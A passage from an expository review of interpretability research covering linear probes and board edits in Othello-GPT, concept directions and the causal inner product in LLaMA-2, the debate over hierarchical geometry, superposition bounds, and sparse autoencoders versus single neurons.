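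Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the non-linear probe predicted the new color. They repeated this at several consecutive layers, because later layers otherwise restore information about the original board. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

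Nanda and colleagues needed only an addition at each layer:

x → x + αp,

where x is the activation, p is the probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the strength.

| Edit | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) later changed several squares at once by adding several vectors, again with almost no errors.

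The success of these edits is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, which may rest on information that the network never uses. After an edit, the network's later layers produce the prediction, and nobody trained them to respond to edits. The rules of Othello also determine in advance which moves are legal on the edited board, and an edit along an irrelevant direction would be very unlikely to remove exactly the newly illegal moves and add exactly the newly legal ones. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, which makes it hard to argue that the network was recalling a similar game.

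Li and colleagues' edits worked nearly as well, even though they had concluded that the representation was non-linear, so successful edits alone don't settle whether it is linear. Nanda and colleagues' additional evidence is that one fixed vector for each square and label works across many different boards.

The network also uses more than the board state. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Edits still worked in these later positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using the board.

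*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for a second linear copy of the board. Probes at layer 5 were 99.4 percent accurate. After the researchers erased the probes' directions from the activations, newly trained probes were 33 percent accurate, no better than guessing among three labels.

### When the probe learns the task itself

The first linear probes failed because they were trained to find the wrong concept. A successful probe can also mislead. If an activation contained only a list of the moves so far, a large enough probe could learn the rules of Othello from its training examples and work out the board itself. The probe would be highly accurate even though the network had not computed the board.

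Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. Their control task randomly assigns each word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and keeps that label in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a verb and "quickly" as a noun. Because the labels don't follow grammar, the probe has to memorize the label of each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

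| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging, but it was far better at memorizing arbitrary labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. The linear probe also memorized a lot, scoring 71.2 percent on random labels.

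Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher only because probes can identify individual words more easily from it.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control tasks attribute all of a probe's accuracy on random labels to the probe itself, when the activations may also contribute. The paper's own method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74 percent on a control task, even though the paper's other tests indicated that it was the least likely to learn the task by itself. Such controls are still used and can give clear results. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on networks that track parity (whether a count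 is odd or even) were right at least 99.97 percent of the time, while control probes with shuffled labels stayed at 50 percent.

Li and colleagues used a random network as their control. The non-linear probe did badly there, so it could not work out the board from whatever traces of the moves such a network preserves. This is some evidence that the probe had not merely learned the rules of the game, but it is not conclusive, because a trained network might preserve the moves in a form that is easier to use. The edits are stronger evidence. If the probe had merely learned the rules, there would be no reason to expect edits that change its answer to also change the network's predictions.

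### Choosing the concept after the result

Nanda and colleagues changed the concept after a linear probe had failed. This invites Lee and colleagues' objection to the weak form of the hypothesis, that no failure can count against it if researchers can redefine the feature afterwards. Smith made a similar point in an online discussion, *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?*, noting that one could rescue the claim with a vaguer definition of "feature" and calling this "a common move".

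Nanda and colleagues recognised this difficulty. They imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance, or equally a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and describing the Othello board in terms of black and white was such a preconception.

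The reply to the objection is that the new concept was tested separately, by edits that could have failed. If "mine" and "yours" had merely happened to suit a linear probe and played no part in the network's computation, adding their vectors should not have produced the legal moves of the edited board. The relabelling also applied a single rule to the whole board, which left little room to adjust it square by square to improve the results.

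I think this reply succeeds for Othello-GPT, though it does not rescue the original claim.

The edits support the claim that this network represents "mine" and "yours" as directions, but the claim that it represents black and white as directions remains false. The "mine" and "yours" claim also came from the same network that was edited to test it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all seven had learned the board layout. This makes it less likely that the board representation is a quirk of one network, but it is not a test of the "mine" and "yours" directions.

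Even the new labels may not be the best description. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg showed that the 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels, share a common structure. Their probe learns one vector for each square and one for each label, and combines them to read the board. It reached 99 percent accuracy with a little over half as many weights as the separate linear probes. Among the learned square vectors, about 60 percent of a square's nearest neighbors were also its neighbors on the board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg claim only that the network's directions can be factored this way, not that the network itself builds the board like this.

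## Word pairs in LLaMA-2: a formal definition of a concept direction

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) uses pairs of words to specify what it means to change one concept and leave everything else unchanged. Researchers need a way to specify this because language has no equivalent of the rules of Othello, which determine which moves should become legal when an edit flips a disc.

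Their theory concerns the last step of a language model. After reading a context x, such as "Long live the", the model has a final activation λ(x). The unembedding matrix contains a vector γ(y) of the same length for every token y, and the chance that y comes next is

P(y | x) ∝ exp( λ(x) · γ(y) ),

where ∝ means "proportional to". If the dot product is larger by 2 for "queen" than for "king", then "queen" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

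### One direction for words, another for contexts

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays the same. They specify it by its counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language (English or French) are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot undergo both changes at once.

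A concept W has a direction γ_W in the space of word vectors if, for every pair,

γ(queen) − γ(king) = α γ_W, with α > 0.

This is the offset from the word analogies, except that its length α may differ between pairs. The link to probing takes one line, because the sum that turns scores into probabilities cancels out:

log [ P(queen | x) / P(king | x) ] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x) · γ_W.

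So γ_W works as a linear probe on the final activation without any training. Unlike a trained probe, it would not pick up a correlation such as French texts being mostly about men.

The second definition uses pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". A concept has a direction λ_W in the space of contexts if the difference between any two contexts that change the odds of W, and of nothing separable from it, is a positive multiple of λ_W. Park and colleagues prove that

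λ_W · γ_W > 0, and λ_W · γ_Z = 0 for every concept Z that is causally separable from W.

This makes λ_W a steering vector. The first condition means that adding it to λ(x) raises the odds of "queen" over "king", and the second means that the odds of "roi" over "king" stay the same. In practice, context pairs that differ in only one concept are hard to find, so Park and colleagues looked for a way to calculate λ_W from γ_W.

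### Why ordinary angles can mislead

The probabilities depend only on dot products between a context vector and a word vector. If we multiply the first number in every word vector by 3 and divide the first number in every context vector by 3, all the dot products stay the same. More generally, for any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β, the replacement

γ → Aγ + β, λ → A⁻ᵀλ

leaves every probability unchanged, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with rows and columns swapped. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one version over another.

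The angles between word vectors do change, however. Take four made-up vectors:

- king (0, 0) and queen (2, 0)
- roi (2, 2) and reine (4, 2)

The gender offset is (2, 0) and the offset from English to French is (2, 2), so the angle between them is 45 degrees. Tripling the first coordinate of each offset gives (6, 0) and (6, 2), which shrinks the angle to 18 degrees, although the model makes the same predictions. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports the same effect in image classifiers. Changes of coordinates that left a network's function intact altered its cosine similarities and which images were nearest neighbors.

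Angles depend on the choice of an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors. The ordinary dot product is one such rule. Park and colleagues propose a causal inner product, meaning one under which the directions of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. To find one, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us almost nothing about its gender. They also assume that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the space, which would mean 4,096 of them in the model they tested. The formula they use is

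⟨u, v⟩ = u · Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. It records how much each number varies across the vocabulary and how the numbers vary together. The assumptions allow a whole family of inner products, and Park and colleagues chose this one for simplicity, without a principle that singles it out.

In the example, the average word vector is (2, 1), and the covariance matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the French offset (2, 2) by this inverse gives (0, 2), whose dot product with the gender offset (2, 0) is 0, so the two concepts are now perpendicular. They stay perpendicular after the stretch because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors.

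The same matrix turns a word direction into a steering vector:

λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W.

For gender, this gives (2, −2). Suppose the context vector is (0, 0), so all four words are equally likely, and we add either half the steering vector or half the plain gender offset.

| Added to the context | king | queen | roi | reine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| (1, −1), half the steering vector | 6% | 44% | 6% | 44% |
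| (1, 0), half the plain offset | 1% | 10% | 10% | 78% |

Both additions raise the chance of a feminine word from 50 to 88 percent. But the plain offset also raises the chance of a French word to 88 percent, while the steering vector leaves it at 50.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. They used 27 concepts, most from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, with 4 to 63 word pairs each. Each word had to be a single token, which ruled out "princess" because LLaMA-2 splits it into "prin" and "cess". Some noise remained, since the French word "est" is also the first token of "estuary".

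For each pair, they averaged the offsets of all the other pairs for the same concept and measured how far the pair's own offset lay along that average. For 26 concepts, including gender, plurals, capitals and translation, the pairs lined up with the average much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

This is an easier test than solving analogies, where the offset has to lead to one word out of the whole vocabulary. Random word pairs are also a weaker comparison than the shuffled pairs that Fournier and colleagues used, so the result for capitals may partly reflect a general offset between countries and cities.

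Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Most of the exceptions made sense. The ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, and so did the four translation concepts. The change from lower to upper case overlapped with translations involving English or German, perhaps because German capitalizes all nouns.

The ordinary dot product also did fairly well in LLaMA-2, although the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, the dot product failed to capture the relations between concepts, while the causal inner product still worked. So cosine similarity may reflect how concepts are related in one model but not in another.

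Park and colleagues also tested the directions for probing and steering. The French-to-Spanish direction, calculated from word pairs alone, separated contexts taken from French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. To test steering, they added the gender vector in 15 contexts where "king" was the most likely next word. This raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but not of "King" over "king", as the theory predicts.

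With enough steering, the most likely word after "Long live the" became "queen", and "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman", with "queen" second. The vector made feminine words in general more likely. Unlike the edits in Othello-GPT, these edits changed only the final activation, so no later layer processed them.

### Categories and hierarchies

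Many concepts do not come in opposite pairs. There is no natural counterpart to "dog" that differs from it only in not being an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to such concepts by giving each one a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. In coordinates where the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product, the vector for "animal" should satisfy

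v_animal · g(y) = |v_animal|²

for every animal word y, where g(y) is the transformed word vector. All animal words then have the same projection onto it.

A category with several members, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, is represented as a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the members' vectors. In the simplest case the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four.

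Hierarchies of concepts appear as perpendicular vectors. The step from "animal" to "mammal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal", because specifying the kind of animal should not change how strongly a word is represented as an animal. In two dimensions, for example, "animal" could be (2, 0), "mammal" (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is then (0, 1), and the step from "bird" to "mammal" is (0, 2), both perpendicular to (2, 0). Park and colleagues reported this pattern for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3, using WordNet, a database that sorts words into categories and subcategories.

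Golechha and Nandi (2024), in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, ran the published code on concepts where the pattern should not appear. They reported that sadness and joy were perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They also reported that categories of about a hundred unrelated words each formed simplices.

They attribute this to random vectors being nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. The cosine similarity of two random vectors with n numbers averages 0 and has a variance of 1/n. Its typical size is therefore 1/√n, or about 0.02 in Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions. Simplices are also unsurprising, since any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

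The causal inner product strengthens the effect. It amounts to whitening the word vectors, which means rescaling the space so that they vary equally in every direction. Before whitening, a few directions with large variance can make unrelated vectors partly align. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) concluded that the results on right angles and polytopes are trivially true in high dimensions.

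Kiho Park replied below the first post. Using the same word lists, he calculated a cosine similarity of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and of 0.68 between sadness and the step from joy to sadness, which means the second pair is far from perpendicular. He agreed that the original experiments had lacked baselines and described two new ones.

The first baseline replaced the parent concept with a random one, after which the right angle disappeared. Lee and colleagues object that this was bound to happen. If m is the vector for "mammal" and r is an unrelated vector, then

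(m − r) · r = m · r − |r|² ≈ −|r|²,

which is never close to zero, whatever the model has learned.

The second baseline used shuffled word vectors, so that "animal" might consist of "dog", "sandwich" and "France". The right angles still appeared, because the words used for the smaller category were also among those used for the larger one. When Park split the words to remove this overlap, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

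This last comparison is the best evidence in the exchange. If m stands for "mammal" and a for "animal", the right angle requires (m − a) · a = 0, or m · a = |a|². The vector for "mammal" must then contain the whole vector for "animal", and random vectors would not overlap this much. When the sets of words don't overlap, the real categories must share something that carries over from one set to another.

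The objection weakens the earlier finding that separable concepts such as gender and language are perpendicular more than it weakens the other results, because unrelated vectors would also be nearly perpendicular. It does not explain why the offsets within each of 26 concepts pointed in similar directions, since random offsets would not, or why steering changed one concept and not another.

Even if the hierarchical pattern is real, it need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives the pattern from how often words appear near each other, as Korchinski and colleagues did for analogies. In word2vec vectors, the directions of greatest variance separate broad categories, and directions of lower variance separate finer ones. The same pattern appears in large language models. On this account,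 the right angles are approximate and result from word statistics.

### Why training might favor directions

Park and colleagues describe what follows if concepts have directions, but not why a language model would learn them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of text. In this model, every token corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or not and female or not. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next token is royal, but not whether it is female. The chance of each next token depends only on what the context has settled.

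Jiang and colleagues' first result resembles the earlier proofs for word vectors. If the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, regardless of the other concepts, then the gender offsets are parallel, at least within the space those contexts span. They consider this condition too strict for real language, and their main result concerns gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors.

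Consider a context that settles the gender as female and another that settles it as male, with fixed vectors f₁ and f₀. For each word pair, let Δ be the vector for the female word minus the vector for the male one. This part of the training problem consists of minimizing the sum, over all pairs, of

exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀).

The sum gets closer to zero as Δ grows but never reaches it, so training keeps lengthening Δ, and every pair's offset grows in the same direction. Suppose f₁ is (0, 1) and f₀ is (0, −1), and the offsets for two word pairs start as exact opposites, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Training changes only the second number, so the initial difference between the offsets stays the same size while the offsets get longer. Their cosine similarity rises to 0.92 at (1, 5) and (−1, 5), and to 0.98 at (1, 10) and (−1, 10).

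Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity approaches 1 in the limit. The word offsets also line up with the difference between the two contexts if the context vectors are trained too and all the vectors involved start out perpendicular and equally long. Random vectors in high dimensions roughly meet the starting condition.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, offsets for the same concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more, both among words and among contexts. The representations stayed linear when the researchers left out some contexts or some combinations of concepts. For LLaMA-2, they took the same sentences in French and Spanish and averaged the differences between their final activations. This average was more similar to the French-to-Spanish word direction than to the directions for unrelated concepts, though the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

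The proof covers only the part of the training problem in which a context makes one of the two words impossible. Real contexts seldom do this, and real tokens don't match combinations of concepts one to one. The simulations also produced nearly perpendicular directions for concepts that depended on each other, so a right angle between two directions is poor evidence that the concepts are separable.

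### The last layer and the middle layers

In the theory of Jiang and colleagues, each context has its own adjustable vector, and there are no layers. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a particular architecture, but it also can't explain what happens inside a transformer. The theorems of Park and colleagues have a similar limit, because they rely on the dot product between an activation and the word vectors, which gives the model's output only at the last layer. An activation at layer 15 still has to pass through attention modules and MLPs, which don't necessarily turn adding the same vector into a constant change in the odds. Park and colleagues left intermediate layers to future work.

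Yet in the studies that Lee and colleagues review, probing and steering for sentiment, toxic language and political perspective work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Probes for dates and places stop improving about halfway through the network. Most of the non-linear representations in the survey come from the last layer, where the theory predicts linear ones.

Lee and colleagues also suggest a way to connect offsets, probes and steering at any layer. Take an offset v, and use the same v as the weights of a probe. Adding αv to an activation h then changes the probe's reading by a fixed amount:

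(h + αv) · v = h · v + α|v|².

This is correct, but it shows only that the probe's reading changes, not that the model's output does.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looks for linear structure between layers instead. It fits a linear map from the activation for a specific item at an earlier layer to the activation for its category at a later one. This also works for names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category "baseball player", which the method based on single word vectors cannot handle. The paper treats recovering and steering a category as weaker evidence than an edit that also fits the rest of the hierarchy.

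### What a stretched axis does to a probe

Using one vector as both offset and probe causes a further problem. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a representation must specify which changes of coordinates count as mere redescriptions. (In mathematics, a group action is a set of such changes together with a rule for how each one transforms the objects in question.) If h is an activation, v an offset and w the weights of a probe, then replacing h by Ah requires

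v → Av, but w → A⁻ᵀw.

The offset is a difference between activations, so stretching the activations stretches the offset in the same way. The probe has to change in the opposite way to give the same output.

Suppose the offset and the probe are both (1, 1), and we triple the first number in every activation. The offset becomes (3, 1) and the probe becomes (1/3, 1). Their dot product is still 2, since 1/3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 2, but their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.6.

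The difference is clearer in steering. If the later weights compensate for the stretch, the network computes the same function as before, and adding the new offset (3, 1) has the same effect as adding (1, 1) did before the stretch. But steering with the probe now gives a different result, because adding its new weights (1/3, 1) has the effect that adding (1/9, 1) would have had before, which is mostly a move along the second axis.

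Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into offsets works under every invertible change of coordinates, except the one that always returns zero. Choosing an inner product gives a rule, but the resulting offsets depend on that choice. The causal inner product is one explicit choice, and the dispute with Golechha and colleagues is partly about whether it is a good one. Researchers who steer with probe weights, or who use a difference-in-means vector as a probe, usually rely on the ordinary dot product without saying so.

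This matters more in some parts of the network than in others. An attention module compares two sets of vectors, queries and keys, by taking their dot products. In the standard design, one can stretch the keys in any way and adjust the queries to match without changing the output, so the angles between keys can change while the model computes the same thing. The same adjustment doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles measured there.

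Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about that network. But in their view, researchers who want to draw a more general conclusion from such angles have to show that the angles stay the same across training runs, and few studies do.

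## Superposition: storing more concepts than there are dimensions

A layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model that can write about towns, diseases, chess openings and programming errors seems to need far more concepts than that. If each concept has its own direction, many directions must overlap a little, even those for unrelated concepts. Researchers call this superposition.

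### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on toy models, trained very small networks on features they had chosen themselves. Each input is a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature is 0 in most inputs and takes a random value between 0 and 1 in the rest. The network compresses the list x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

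Each column of W is the vector for one feature, and the rows of Wᵀ are the same vectors, used as probes. The list b holds one constant per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training reduces the squared difference between x′ and x, weighting some features more than others.

In one experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with the vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

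Neighboring vectors in the pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31, and all other pairs have a similarity of −0.81. If one feature is active with strength 1, the probes for its two neighbors read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, and a slightly negative bias b removes the 0.31 readings. Without the ReLU, the networks never learned superposition.

The pentagon fails when two features that are not neighbors appear together. Their vectors add up to 0.62 times the vector of the feature between them. This is the same activation that the middle feature would produce alone at 0.62 strength, so no probe of any kind could tell the two cases apart. But if each feature is present 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 8 percent of inputs, so the network still makes a smaller total error by storing all five than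 by dropping three.

So ordinary training can produce superposition when features are rare. This result may not hold for language models, because the tested networks were trained only to reconstruct independent features.

### How much noise the overlaps add

In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity of two random directions is 1/64, or about 0.016. Suppose an activation is the sum of 20 random feature vectors of length 1, and we use the vector of another, absent feature as a probe. Each active feature adds or subtracts about 1/64. These contributions partly cancel, so the total is typically

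√20 / 64 ≈ 0.07.

If all 20 happened to have the same sign, it would be 20/64, or about 0.31. A feature that is present reads about 1, give or take 0.07, so a threshold of 0.5 separates present from absent features easily. The margin shrinks as more features become active:

| Active features | Typical noise | False readings above 0.5 among a million absent features |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | practically none |
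| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 |
| 200 | 0.22 | about 12,000 |

Superposition can therefore hold a very large number of features, provided that only a few are active at a time.

### The price of reading linearly

Garg and colleagues, who separated linear representation from linear accessibility, calculated how many dimensions each requires. They assume that a layer stores m features as a sum of vectors, that at most k are active at once, and that every reading must be within ε of the true value. Leaving out constants, the number of dimensions is

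- k log(m/k) if the reading may be non-linear
- roughly k² log m if it must be linear.

The first result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. Of all the combinations of features that would produce the activation, the decoder picks the one with the smallest total strength. In the second result, which is new, Garg and colleagues proved that k² log m dimensions are enough and that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

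The number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, whether the features are read linearly or non-linearly. But doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for a non-linear readout and roughly quadruples it for a linear one.

Garg and colleagues prove that k² log m dimensions are enough by picking the feature vectors at random and using each one as its own probe. If every pair of vectors overlaps by less than ε/k, k active features together add less than ε to any reading. The chance that a random pair overlaps by more than this shrinks exponentially with d(ε/k)², where d is the number of dimensions. There are about m² pairs, and for a fixed ε, all of them meet the condition once d is around k² log m.

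The proof of the lower limit starts from a table whose entry in row i and column j is the response of probe i to feature j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to detect its own feature. The table has at most d independent rows, because it is computed from vectors of d numbers. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with too few independent rows can't have ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere.

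The same is true of every sizeable part of the table, so every large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, which concerns how many connections a graph must have, then implies that there are many such pairs. At least one probe must therefore respond to 2k other features with a strength above ε/k. Of these responses, k must have the same sign, so they add up to an error larger than ε when the input contains exactly those k features. Adding a constant and a ReLU to the probe barely changes the limit.

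These guarantees hold for every possible set of active features, including the worst one. With a million features, 20 active and ε = 0.5, the random construction needs about 88,000 dimensions. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) asked how many dimensions are enough for a given set of active features most of the time. That number grows with k log m instead of k² log m. For the same example, Vompa's formula gives about 3,100 dimensions for a 99 percent chance that all million readings are within 0.5 of their correct values, if there is no other noise.

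A layer with 4,096 dimensions could therefore work on typical inputs but fail on some combinations of concepts. Random directions may also be the wrong model for concepts that often occur together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose readings can reinforce each other if their directions are similar. The same overlap can interfere with the readings when a text is about Christmas in July.

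### Cats, happiness and overlapping vectors

Feature vectors can overlap a lot without harming the probes. Made-up numbers for the "cat" and "happy" example from Garg and colleagues show how:

- The feature vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy".
- The probes are (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy".

A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 has the activation 2 × (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The cat probe gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, and the happy probe gives 1. Each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's vector, so that feature doesn't affect its result. Using the cat vector itself as a probe would give 2.6.

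With more features than dimensions the readings can't be perfect, but the same principle applies. Garg and colleagues add one large vector to every feature vector and the same second large vector to every probe. All the feature vectors then point in nearly the same direction, as do all the probes, and each probe is almost perpendicular to the vector of the feature it reads. Linear reading still works, because each probe responds strongly only to its own feature. This geometry disappears if all the vectors must have a length close to 1. Without such a limit, the angle between two feature vectors is poor evidence of whether a probe can tell the features apart.

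### Searching for directions with sparse autoencoders

In a language model, researchers have the activations but not the list of features. A sparse autoencoder tries to find the list by rebuilding each activation h from a few learned vectors. In its basic version, it computes

f = ReLU(Eh + e), ĥ = Df + c.

The list f has many more entries than h, often tens of thousands or millions. Training reduces

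|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where the first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes the use of many features at once. The rows of E act as probes, and the columns of D are the feature vectors. In the cat example, a perfect autoencoder would have (1, −0.75) in E and (1, 0) in D, so neither set of weights alone gives the "true" direction of a feature.

In 2024, Anthropic trained such autoencoders on a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features. One feature was active for texts about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Many people tried a public version, Golden Gate Claude, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability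 Goodfire Lights the Way to AI Safety* recommends for building an intuition about such features.

The experiment showed that a search without labels can find a direction that tracks a recognizable concept and changes the output. This is good evidence for one feature, but the claim that the whole activation is a sum of such features is much broader. A concept may also spread over several entries of the list, as the months of the year do.

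Turning a feature up also assumes that a longer vector means more of the same concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found steering vectors for which this is false. Gradient descent produced a single direction that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four lengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

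Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, and the model may never produce anything like them on its own. Hewitt anticipated this objection but sees no reason to call vectors from sparse autoencoders or differences in means more natural. The result shows that a network can process an added vector in a very non-linear way, so it is risky to assume that two steering vectors tested separately will still work when combined. It is weaker evidence about how the model stores its own features, and Hewitt grants that some directions may be truly linear.

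### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's residual stream with the best reconstructions of the time made a model predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

Another problem is that a broad feature can split into several narrow ones when the learned list gets longer. A narrow feature can also absorb part of a broad one, leaving the broad one inactive on inputs where it should be active.

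*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two comparisons from 2025 to support its claim that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse autoencoders. This makes sense for a concept that a researcher can name. A linear probe for truth is trained on statements labelled true or false, while an autoencoder is trained to rebuild activations and may not have an entry for truth. But an autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to label.

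The autoencoder may also be unable to recover some features. Its encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, so the limit that Garg and colleagues proved for linear probes applies to it. Vompa points out that a transformer could in principle pack features more densely than this limit allows and recover them in several steps. Vompa's version of the autoencoder therefore corrects its first estimate repeatedly.

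### Features on single neurons

Much of the original motivation for sparse autoencoders came from polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was the leading explanation for such neurons.

A neuron can respond to more than one feature without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the vectors are perpendicular and there are no more features than dimensions.

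In a transformer, neurons are the hidden units of an MLP. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. Researchers can rotate the residual stream freely, but not the neuron activations, because the MLP applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately. This encourages features to line up with single neurons during training.

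Arora, Wu and colleagues found that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by looking at the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are". Using the neurons themselves instead cut the number of components needed to explain the choice by a factor of about 100. With a better method for scoring each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons nearly reproduced the model's preference when the researchers fixed all the others at their average values. This was about as compact as an explanation based on sparse autoencoders.

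In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7 percent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

Cammarata also revisited the image classifier behind the early examples. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames architectural problems and weak tools, rather than superposition, for the neurons that were hard to interpret in the original.

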